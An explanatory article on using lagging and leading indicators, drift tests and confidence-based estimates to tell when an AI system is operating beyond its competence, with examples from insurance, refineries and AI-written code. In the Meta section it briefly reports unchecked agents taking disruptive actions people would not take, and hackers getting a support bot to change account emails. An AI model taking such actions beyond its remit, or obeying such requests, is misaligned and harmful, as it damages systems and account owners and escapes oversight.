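# Lagging Indicators That an AI System Is Operating Beyond Its Competence

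## What lagging indicators are and what they can reveal

A lagging indicator is a measure that changes only after an error or harm has happened. For an AI system in daily use, typical examples are decisions reversed on appeal, warranty claims, incident reports and complaints. Operators depend on them because a system can handle some cases badly for months while its main performance figures stay good. By the time these indicators change, the system has usually repeated the mistake many times, so much of monitoring consists of finding earlier warnings and deciding how far to trust them.

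### An invented case

A hypothetical home insurer uses an AI system to settle 10,000 small claims a month. Its developers built and tested it on claims for storm damage, burst pipes and theft, and it decided 96% of them correctly. These types of claim make up its *competence range*, the kinds of case on which someone has shown that the system performs acceptably. The insurer then starts to cover home batteries, and 300 of each month's claims concern batteries that failed or caught fire. Those claims are *out of scope* because they fall outside the competence range. A system may still do well on out-of-scope cases, but this one gets half of the battery claims wrong.

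The insurer judges the deployment mainly by one figure, its *headline metric*. If that figure is the number of claims settled without human help, it does not change, because the system settles battery claims as readily as any others. If it is overall accuracy, it falls from 96% to 94.6%. A busy manager could blame that drop on a bad month, even though half of the battery owners are getting the wrong decision.

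Nobody can calculate the 94.6% yet. To score a decision, the insurer needs its *label*, the correct answer or true outcome for that case. If the system wrongly refuses a battery owner's claim, the owner has to appeal and an adjuster has to inspect the battery before a label exists, perhaps four months after the refusal. This wait is the *label delay*. Customers whom the system wrongly paid have no reason to appeal, so their cases may never get labels.

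The system also attaches a confidence to each decision. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the decisions it makes at 90% confidence should be correct. This is true for burst pipes, but on batteries the system still outputs 90% and is right half the time. It is *overconfident* on batteries, and the confidence scores alone don't reveal this.

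The rate of reversals on appeal is the lagging indicator in this story. The share of claims that mention batteries is a *leading indicator*, a measure that can change before harm shows, and it would have jumped in the first week. If the insurer had noticed, it could have set the system to abstain on battery claims and answer the rest, which is called *selective prediction*. *Coverage*, the share of cases that the system handles itself, would then have dropped from 100% to 97%. The system would have *escalated* the remaining 3%, handing them to a human adjuster or a more capable system. A more drastic step is a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version, a narrower use or human work.

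### How the cases can change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it now receives. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the standard taxonomy, which sorts shifts by what stays fixed. Here, X is the input and Y is the correct answer.

In the simplest kind of distribution shift, called covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

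Alternatively, an outcome can become more or less common while the features associated with each outcome stay the same. This is usually called prior probability shift or label shift. Medical diagnosis is a natural example because, as *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) explains, the disease causes the symptoms. During an influenza epidemic, the typical influenza patient has the same fever and cough as in any other year, but there are more such patients. A fever therefore indicates influenza more often than it did in July, and a diagnostic system calibrated in July will understate the risk.

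*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for the same input. In the credit-scoring paper's example, the economy or loan policy changes suddenly, and an applicant who would have repaid last year now defaults despite having the same income and debts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because training data can't prepare it for an arbitrary change in which answers are correct. Concept shift is also hard to detect because, in its basic form, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so a monitor that compares this month's inputs with last year's finds no difference.

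The battery claims fit this scheme imperfectly. Asking whether the correct answer has changed makes sense only if there was an old answer to compare with, and for batteries there was none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that when new inputs have no counterpart in the old data, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined and can't be estimated from any amount of data. The paper proposes a replacement that is well defined in such cases. Operators therefore need new labels for a wholly new kind of case, because the old ones have no bearing on it.

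### Three causes that look alike from outside

Suppose that reversals on appeal start to rise. The cause could be out-of-scope claims, a software update that made the system worse, or a data feed that stopped delivering repair costs. The system might also never have been good enough, even on burst pipes.

A constant fault is easy to miss because label delay can make it look like a decline. If an insurer's system refuses 60 valid claims every month from launch, and 10 of each month's refusals are reversed on appeal in each of the following six months, total monthly reversals rise by 10 a month until they reach 60, then stay there. A chart by date of reversal shows six months of steady deterioration, even though the system has not changed. If the insurer instead counts reversals by the month of the original decision, and waits until each month's appeals have finished, the chart shows a flat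 line at 60.

Out-of-scope cases cause errors that cluster in one kind of claim and begin when that kind starts to arrive, while performance on storm and theft claims holds steady. A bad update usually causes errors on familiar claims too, starting on the day of the release. Rerunning the current version on the original test claims will often reveal a bad update, because the score drops. The same test won't find a broken data feed, because the stored test claims still have all their fields. To find one, an engineer has to fill in the missing data in recent claims by hand and see whether the decisions change.

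None of these checks is conclusive, and two causes can operate at once. They're still worth doing because each cause needs a different remedy. Restoring last month's version fixes a bad update, but it won't help with battery claims if that version wasn't trained on them either. Repairing a feed takes perhaps a day of engineering work. If the system was never good enough, there is no better version to restore, and the insurer has to rethink what it believed about the system's competence range.

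### The distinction in industrial safety

Late evidence was a more serious problem for chemical plants and refineries. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked with the Chemical Industries Association on a guide to the problem, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254. The guide begins with the complaint that too many organisations rely on failure data and so improve things only after something has gone wrong. HSE adds that whether a failure ends in a minor leak or a catastrophe is often a matter of chance.

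HSE proposes "dual assurance", which means using one leading and one lagging indicator for each important safeguard. Managers first write down the outcome that the safeguard should deliver, for example that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because its parts wore out. The lagging indicator counts the times the safeguard did not deliver that outcome. They choose the leading indicator last, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule.

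Leading and lagging indicators can disagree. If the leading indicators look poor but the outcome is satisfactory, HSE infers that they're probably too remote from the control that matters. If they are on target and closely linked to the safeguard but the outcome is still poor, HSE infers that the safeguard itself probably doesn't work. In both cases HSE judges the safeguard by the outcome. That seems right when bad outcomes are common, but when they're rare, a satisfactory outcome may be luck, and HSE's own remark about chance is a reason not to dismiss poor leading indicators too quickly.

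HSE counts a near miss as a lagging indicator if it reveals the failure of a significant control. For the insurer, a wrongful refusal that a clerk catches before the letter goes out would count as a lagging indicator, like a reversal on appeal, because the error has already happened even though it hasn't caused harm.

A well-known example of relying on the wrong lagging indicator comes from BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up a panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to review safety oversight and culture at its five American refineries. The panel was not asked to investigate the causes of the accident, but it found that BP had a "false sense of confidence" because it took improving personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel,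 2007). Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety concerns leaks, over-pressure and corrosion, which seldom injure anyone but can injure many people at once when they do.

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the cause. In its final report, from March 2007, the CSB agreed about the injury rate and noted that the site's managers had reported a "best ever" figure to a visiting BP chief executive in July 2004. Meanwhile, incidents in which the refinery lost containment of its materials rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. According to the CSB, BP tracked this measure but did not manage it.

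In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) argued that BP's injury rate failed because it measured personal safety, not because it was a lagging indicator. It would have failed just as badly had it arrived early. Loss of containment is also a lagging indicator, and it had been giving the right warning for two years. The Baker panel blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators in one passage, yet it went on to recommend a composite of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging. I think Hopkins's objection holds and applies equally to the insurer. Customer approval or volume handled can be prompt and accurate without showing whether the decisions are right.

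Hopkins adds that a lagging indicator works only when the events are frequent enough to form a rate. Several hundred leaks a year are enough, but explosions at a single site are too rare, so whoever monitors them has to track a more common precursor, going no further back in the chain of events than necessary. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a month will often make ordinary errors frequently enough to meet this condition, though the errors that ruin someone may be too rare.

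After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the CSB found the same preoccupation with worker injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor Transocean that had been seen at Texas City, Insurance Journal (2012) reported. The terms "leading" and "lagging" also remained ambiguous. Hopkins showed that HSE's guide classes an alarm that fails during a routine test as leading in some places and lagging in others, and *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) was still discussing the ambiguity 15 years later. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, written by one of HSG254's authors, argues that the critical factor was always whether a system delivers its intended outcome, and that people have forgotten this.

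Monitoring of deployed AI is at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on it in 2025 and reviewed the literature. It reported repeated calls for guidance on methods as basic as incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

### Why late evidence is still needed

Operators need late signals because early ones can fail, as they did before the explosion at the Texas City refinery. According to the CSB, at 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, a tower there held 158 feet of liquid while the control system indicated 7.9 feet. The instrument showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a second alarm never went off.

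Even an accurate early signal measures something other than the outcome. The Baker panel gives the example of overdue inspections. A refinery can have none and its equipment can still fail. Hopkins makes the general point with the example of Chinese coal mines. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

With AI systems the early signal is often a change in the inputs, and the same change can be consistent with different error rates. Suppose half of the insurer's claims arrive with a repair invoice. Of the claims with an invoice 90% are valid, and of those without one 50% are, which makes 70% overall. One month the share with an invoice drops to 40%. Customers may have stopped bothering with paperwork, in which case the rates of 90% and 50% still hold and 66% of all claims are valid. Or invalid claims may have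 become more common, while valid and invalid claims each carry an invoice as often as before. In that case only 49% of all claims are valid, and if a system pays every claim with an invoice, 79% of the claims it pays are valid, down from 90%.

The share of claims with an invoice is the same in both scenarios. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under the paper's assumptions, a change in inputs cannot be distinguished from a change in how common each outcome is using data alone. The insurer can use tests for shift to detect in the first week that something has changed, but it has to wait for adjusters to examine some of the claims to learn whether 66% or 49% are valid.

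## Choosing indicators that can contradict the headline metric

Late outcomes are worth waiting for only if they could show that the headline metric is misleading. Some can't, because whatever keeps the metric high also keeps them steady. It helps to know how the metric can stay high while a system gets more and more out-of-scope cases wrong.

### Averaging over easy cases

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month. Of these, 95% are in scope, and it gets 98% of them right. The other 5% are out of scope, and it gets 60% of them right. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

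Over the next year the out-of-scope share grows to 8%, while the developers raise in-scope accuracy to 99.24%. Overall accuracy is now 0.92 × 99.24% + 0.08 × 60%, which is 96.1% again.

| Kind of case | Cases, before | Errors, before | Cases, after | Errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 9,500 | 190 | 9,200 | 70 |
| Out of scope | 500 | 200 | 800 | 320 |
| All | 10,000 | 390 | 10,000 | 390 |

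If all errors are equally serious, the operator is no worse off than before, and the average is a fair summary. But the operator could avoid up to 320 of the 390 errors by sending 800 cases to people, and the overall figure doesn't show this. In-scope gains also can't offset a growing out-of-scope share indefinitely, because in-scope accuracy can't exceed 100%. Once the out-of-scope share passes 9.75%, overall accuracy will fall below 96.1% even if the system gets every in-scope case right.

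A test set that the developers assembled before launch makes the system look even better. It probably contains only in-scope cases, so the system's score on it rises from 98% to about 99.2% in the same year that out-of-scope errors rise by 60%.

Managers also cannot rely on their own sense of which cases are hard. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. It argues that AI assistance improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about as difficult. A manager who checks a few difficult-looking cases each month could easily miss the ones the system gets wrong.

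### Activity, approval and quiet repairs

A headline metric that counts activity, such as claims settled without human help, includes the wrong decisions along with the right ones.

User approval has a different weakness. Users often can't tell whether an answer is right. A battery owner who doesn't know that the policy covers batteries may give a wrongful refusal five stars because it was quick and polite. Experts can misjudge their tools too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which code completion tools had modest or no measurable effects, although developers thought well of them.

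Staff can also hide errors without meaning to. If a clerk quietly corrects a wrongful refusal, the records contain one more correct decision and no trace of the mistake. Such corrections can use up much of the time AI saves. Hardman's *The Illusion AI Productivity Gains* reports a survey of 3,200 business leaders by the software company Workday, in which 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week with AI but lost nearly 40% of that saving to rework. A vendor survey is weak evidence for the exact figure, but if 40% is about right, a company that counts only the hours saved overstates its gain by about two thirds.

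### Meta's Project OT

Meta is a well-documented case of activity growing much faster than results. Katie Paul reported on it for Reuters in August 2026, in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, using internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people.

In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation). Under the plan, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves planned for May and November. Meta says the 60% applied to scenarios for certain teams and that it never intended a cut of that size across the company.

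In March, before the layoffs began, Meta's infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the growth in AI-generated code. According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next day and cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

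In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, posted that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. According to other internal posts reported by TechSpot, major technical and security incidents were up 40% on the previous year, and the time employees spent responding to them was up 70%. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

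Judging the agents by code changes would have suggested that output had more than tripled. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) credits Meta with recognising the problem in its own data and cancelling the second wave in time. That may be too generous. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* notes that employees were in revolt by May, some investors were questioning the spending, and Reuters could not determine what prompted the reversal. The clearest point about the timing is Cornelißen's observation that about three months passed between the first internal warning and the first public incident.

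### Did incidents rise only because volume did?

More changes mean more chances to break something, so Meta's incidents could have risen even if the average change was no less safe than before. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Code changes grew to 3.2 times their earlier level and incidents to 1.4 times, so incidents per code change fell by 56%. Incidents per feature that reached users rose by only 3%. These ratios are rough, because the 220% increase in code changes covers internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incidents may come from anywhere in the company. Still, neither ratio suggests that the average change became much more dangerous.

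High volume can also cause outages simply by adding load. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) describes five incidents in one month at GitHub, the code-hosting platform, and ties them to growth in its automation service and its AI coding assistant.

Volume explains less of the time spent. If incidents rose 40% and hours rose 70%, the average incident took about 21% more work. Staffing is a plausible cause. Infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to data labelling for AI training around the time of the layoffs, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter. Some of those engineers had critical knowledge of their systems, and those who remained presumably needed longer to find faults. The cuts came in May, so they can't explain the warnings of March and April, but they could have inflated the incident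 figures if those include the weeks that followed.

The most famous incident may have had little to do with either. In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page. By Gergely's account, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on an account. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift blamed a design that let the model take privileged actions without privileged access controls, a flaw that writing less code would not have fixed.

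So the Meta figures are good evidence that code changes were a poor measure of results, but much weaker evidence that the agents were working beyond their competence. Settling that would require breaking the incidents down by kind of change and by whether a person or an agent made it.

### Doubled output with a flat share of reversals

He and colleagues had more detailed records from an unnamed mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the codebase) within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of the total.

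This is closer to Meta's experience than it sounds. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and their total pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so reverts increased in number but made up a smaller share of the work. Meta's incidents also rose by 40% while code changes rose much faster. At either company, a manager would see deterioration in the raw count but improvement after dividing it by volume.

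Both managers would be partly right, because the count measures how much damage people have to deal with and the rate measures how risky the average change is. Spotify seems to have treated higher volume as a reason for caution in itself. After its monthly merged changes more than doubled, it reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed its testing and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

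The share of reverts stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A second check gives this some support. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers warn that growing volume dilutes the reverted share, and that it misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Pull requests for bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than the total. Without data from the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

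A revert also depends on somebody noticing a fault, and people at this company were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Averaging can also hide a problem in the company-wide reverted share, just as it kept accuracy at 96.1%. AI adoption raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As newer code makes up more of the total, it has more influence on the overall reverted share. That share might therefore fall even if AI is doing badly on the company's oldest code, which dates from 2012.

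### Measuring what finally gets delivered

An operator can measure the finished product of the work instead of counting errors. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%, and the cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than those who didn't, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, so 140% may be the fairer comparison with the 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total usage didn't.

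Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Extra AI-written code therefore achieves little unless people also do more reviewing, testing and releasing.

This gap resembles the one between Meta's 220% and 36%, and it appears across so many developers that Meta's layoffs can't fully explain it. It doesn't measure error, however, because the extra code may be correct and waiting for a reviewer, and an app with no users may work perfectly. A measure of delivered results can contradict a count of activity, but an operator who suspects that a system is operating beyond its competence also needs a measure of failure.

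### What the usual indicators miss

Most lagging indicators record an error only after somebody has noticed it and done something about it. The table compares eight of them.

| Indicator | Typical delay | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal reversals | Months | People who don't appeal, and errors in the customer's favour | Make appeals harder, or settle before a ruling |
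| Repeat contacts | Days to weeks | Customers who give up or believe a wrong answer | Log the second contact as a new problem |
| Reopened tickets | Days to weeks | Problems that return under a new ticket | Lock tickets soon after closing them |
| Human overrides | Minutes to days | Cases nobody reviews, 32% of pull requests by the end of the study by He and colleagues | Approve without reading, or discourage overrides |
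| Reverted code | Days to weeks | Defects, incidents and poor maintainability, according to He and colleagues | Patch the fault without reverting, or add easy changes to dilute the share |
| Warranty claims | Months to years | Failures after the warranty ends | Narrow the warranty, or pay for repairs as goodwill |
| Adverse events | Hours to years | Harm that nobody connects with the system | Record the cause as user error, or lower the severity grade |
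| Hours spent on incidents | Days to months | Faults that nobody declares an incident | Close incidents early, or book the hours to other work |

Measurements support parts of the rows on overrides and reverted code, and Meta's experience shows how hours can rise faster than incidents. The other entries follow from how each process works. All the delays are rough estimates, which an operator should replace with figures from its own records.

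Overrides are the fastest of the eight and perhaps the easiest to misread, because a falling override rate may mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined code review at 224 organisations with public AI repositories, found that the rate of human review fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30% among contributors it classes as "fleet operators". The rate held at about 80% for pull requests without detectable AI use. Pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat the code.

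*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret unless you also know what share of cases someone reviewed.

The same kind of pairing helps expose gaming. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working once it becomes a target. A manager who has to reduce appeal reversals can do so by making the appeal form longer. Reporting the number of appeals beside the number of reversals makes this easier to spot.

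### Picking three or four indicators

Even a good lagging indicator can fail if nobody splits it by type of case. Suppose that one in five errors made by the earlier system with 96.1% accuracy ends in a reversal on appeal. Total reversals stay at 78 a month after the change, so the total reveals no more than the headline metric does. Splitting the total by type shows that in-scope reversals fall from 38 to 14 a month, while out-of-scope reversals rise from 40 to 64.

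The split has to include both counts and rates. The reversal rate for out-of-scope cases is 8% in both periods, because the system handles them no worse than before. Comparing this with the in-scope rate, which starts at only 0.4%, shows which kind of case the system handles badly. Counts are also needed to show that the problem is growing, because the system now receives more out-of-scope cases.

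For the home insurer, a workable procedure would be:

1. **Start from the harm.** Write down what a wrong decision does to people before looking at which data are available. The insurer's main errors are refusing valid claims and paying invalid ones.

2. **Test each candidate against an imagined failure.** Suppose that the system gets half of the battery claims wrong. Reversals on appeal would eventually rise, but the number of claims settled wouldn't change. Discard any candidate that would stay flat.

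3. **Keep three or four that depend on different people noticing.** The insurer could use adjusters' overrides, reversals on appeal, and hours that staff spend correcting decisions. None of these would find many wrongful payments, so the fourth should be errors found in a random sample of paid claims. With a dozen indicators, one will often look bad by chance, and staff will learn to ignore it.

4. **Split them by facts known when the case arrives.** Product and cause of loss would do for claims, and age of repository for code. The system's own categories are risky, because it may file a battery fire under house fires. Choose the categories before seeing the results, keep one for "other", and have someone read a few of its cases every month, since a new kind of claim may first turn up there.

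5. **Keep the categories large enough to count.** A category with 20 cases a month will rarely produce enough reversals for a meaningful monthly rate. The insurer can add up a quarter's cases or merge similar categories, though it shouldn't merge a suspected out-of-scope group into a familiar one.

6. **Report the denominators.** For each type of case, give the number of errors found, the number of cases, and the number that anyone checked. Send the report to someone whose own performance doesn't depend on the headline metric, and agree in advance which results would count as evidence against it.

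## Detecting a shift before outcomes arrive

Most of the indicators in the last section arrive days to years after a decision, but the inputs are available before it, and the system's answers and confidence scores are available when it is made. An operator can use these data to test whether the cases have changed or to estimate how many errors the system is making. Neither task requires labels for the new cases, but estimating errors usually requires labels for some old ones.

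### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Lenders use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether this year's applicants resemble the ones they built a credit score on. An analyst sorts cases into groups, such as income bands, and compares each group's old share p with its new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The sum runs over all groups. No term can be negative, because q − p and the logarithm always have the same sign, so the index is zero only if every share has stayed the same. By convention, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a small change and a PSI above 0.25 indicates a substantial one, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

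Here is an example with three groups, one of which the system handles badly.

| Group | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 98% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 98% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 60% |

When the shares of three groups of cases shift from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.063, below the customary warning level of 0.1. Overall accuracy still falls from 90.4% to 86.6%, so errors per 10,000 cases rise from 960 to 1,340. The PSI formula doesn't include the system's accuracy on each group. The reverse shift would produce the same PSI, but accuracy would rise by 3.8 points.

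Small groups have little effect on the population stability index (PSI). If battery claims grow from 0.1% of a home insurer's claims to 3%, and the analyst groups all other claims together, the PSI is 0.099. If the insurer had no battery claims before, the formula divides by zero. The analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends partly on the number chosen. Charting the share of battery claims directly is safer.

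The customary levels also ignore the number of cases and groups. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a correction that divides the PSI by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of old and new cases. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With three groups and 10,000 cases in each period, the PSI would exceed 0.0012 by chance only 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.063 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 100 cases in each period, the same cutoff is 0.12, and 0.063 could easily be due to chance. With ten groups and 100 cases in each period, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance in more than 80% of comparisons.

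The corrected PSI is a *two-sample test*, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of cases. For a numerical input such as claim size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this without grouping the values, using the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

Both methods normally examine one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, expensive claims and new customers may each be as common as before but now tend to occur together. To catch this, an analyst can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on cases it has not seen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that compares the classifier's accuracy with guessing. On 1,000 unseen claims, half old and half new, guessing would get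 about 500 right and would exceed 526 less than 5% of the time. A score of 560 is therefore good evidence of a change, though possibly a harmless one. If the insurer has redesigned its claim form, the classifier may separate old from new perfectly even though the system's decisions are no worse.

### One odd case or a changed population

In the three-group example, Group C was always there and has only become more common. No single case is unusual, so a detector that examines each case alone would find nothing. A very strange claim can also arrive in a month when the population hasn't changed.

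In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried both kinds of detection on aerial photographs. They trained three image classifiers on one collection and applied them to two others, using only the types of scene that the collections shared. Accuracy fell for every classifier on both new collections, by 5 to 14 percentage points. They then ran four tests from each of two open-source tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on *windows* (batches of consecutive cases) of 16, 32 and 64 images.

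Detection generally improved with larger windows. In the pairing with the largest drop in accuracy, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, did well even with windows of 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance seldom detected the shift in small windows. The same detector behaved differently with other classifiers and collections, so this result doesn't establish that one tool is better. The detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a detector that flagged every window would score 100%.

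Testing images one at a time worked much less well. Six methods from a third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scored a shifted image as more unusual than an ordinary one only 71–77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold set to catch 95% of shifted images, the methods also flagged 83–88% of ordinary ones. They were fast, mostly taking less than a millisecond per image, and didn't have to wait for a window of images to fill. A window test can succeed where these methods fail because it combines slight differences across many images. An operator who wants the system to decline individual cases can't average over many images.

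### Window size and repeated tests

Larger windows detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. Suppose group C used to make up 20% of cases. In a window of 25 cases, its share varies by chance with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so a rise to 30% could easily go unnoticed. With 400 cases, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, and the same rise is obvious.

With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.4 points, so even a rise from 20% to 21% is statistically significant, though it lowers accuracy by only 0.38 points. Operators with many cases should therefore decide in advance how large a change matters. Otherwise their tests will flag shifts too small to care about.

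Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week on independent data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the insurer tests 20 inputs separately, it should expect about one false alarm a week. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but each test then needs stronger evidence and will miss more real shifts.

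None of this prevents alarms about real but harmless changes. For example, burst pipes become more common every winter, which isn't a problem if the system handles them well. Comparing January with the previous January reduces seasonal alarms, but not alarms caused by a successful advertising campaign. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers rely on measures of input change even though these correlate weakly with actual loss of performance. This weak correlation is a good reason to try estimating the errors themselves.

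### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An operator can use a system's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased if the confidence scores are calibrated on the new cases, and shows how to calculate an interval around it. For 100 decisions at 90% confidence, the 95% interval is roughly 84% to 96%. This interval accounts only for chance variation, not for errors in calibration.

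In the insurer's case, if the system's confidence averages 96% on other claims and 90% on battery claims, the estimated accuracy is 95.8%, but the true accuracy is 94.6%. Most of the drop in accuracy doesn't show up in the estimate because the system is overconfident on the battery claims that cause it.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a common alternative, *average thresholded confidence*. If the system got 4% of old labelled claims wrong, the analyst finds the confidence level below which 4% of those claims fall, say 62%. If 7% of next month's claims fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 7%. The method works as long as the share of claims below the threshold rises and falls with the error rate, even if those claims aren't the ones the system got wrong. The two don't move together for battery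 claims, since a claim with 90% confidence stays above the threshold whether the decision is right or wrong.

Calibration can break even if the system gets no worse on any group. If the system reports 90.4% confidence for every case in the three-group example, it is perfectly calibrated at first. When group C grows, its accuracy drops to 86.6% but its confidence stays at 90.4%.

*Importance weighting* deals with this by weighting each old labelled case by its group's new share divided by its old share. With weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.5 for groups A, B and C, the weighted accuracy on the old cases is 86.6%, the correct figure. Real inputs don't fall into three clear groups, so analysts estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, as in the test above.

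Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine weighting with confidence in a method called PAPE:

1. Train a classifier to tell labelled old cases from unlabelled new ones.
2. Use its output to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones.
3. With these weights, refit the relationship between the system's scores and the true outcomes.
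4. Apply the refitted relationship to the new cases and average the results.

In the example, this procedure would correct a stated 90.4% to 86.6%. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is no larger than the average calibration error that remains after refitting.

They tested PAPE on US census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and model and more than 36,000 chunks of 2,000 cases. They measured how far each method's accuracy estimates were off in standard errors, a measure of how much accuracy in a chunk varies by chance. For a model that is 90% accurate, one standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. On average, estimates were off by 1.62 standard errors when accuracy was assumed not to have changed, 1.58 with thresholded confidence, 1.04 with importance weighting and 0.97 with PAPE. Even someone who knew the true underlying accuracy would be off by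 about 0.8.

PAPE is therefore only slightly better than simple weighting at estimating accuracy, although both are clearly better than assuming no change. When the real change was within two standard errors, the old test score was accurate enough. Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, which makes one of the tools in the aerial comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom also work there, found on synthetic data that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case, and that plain average confidence often performed best.

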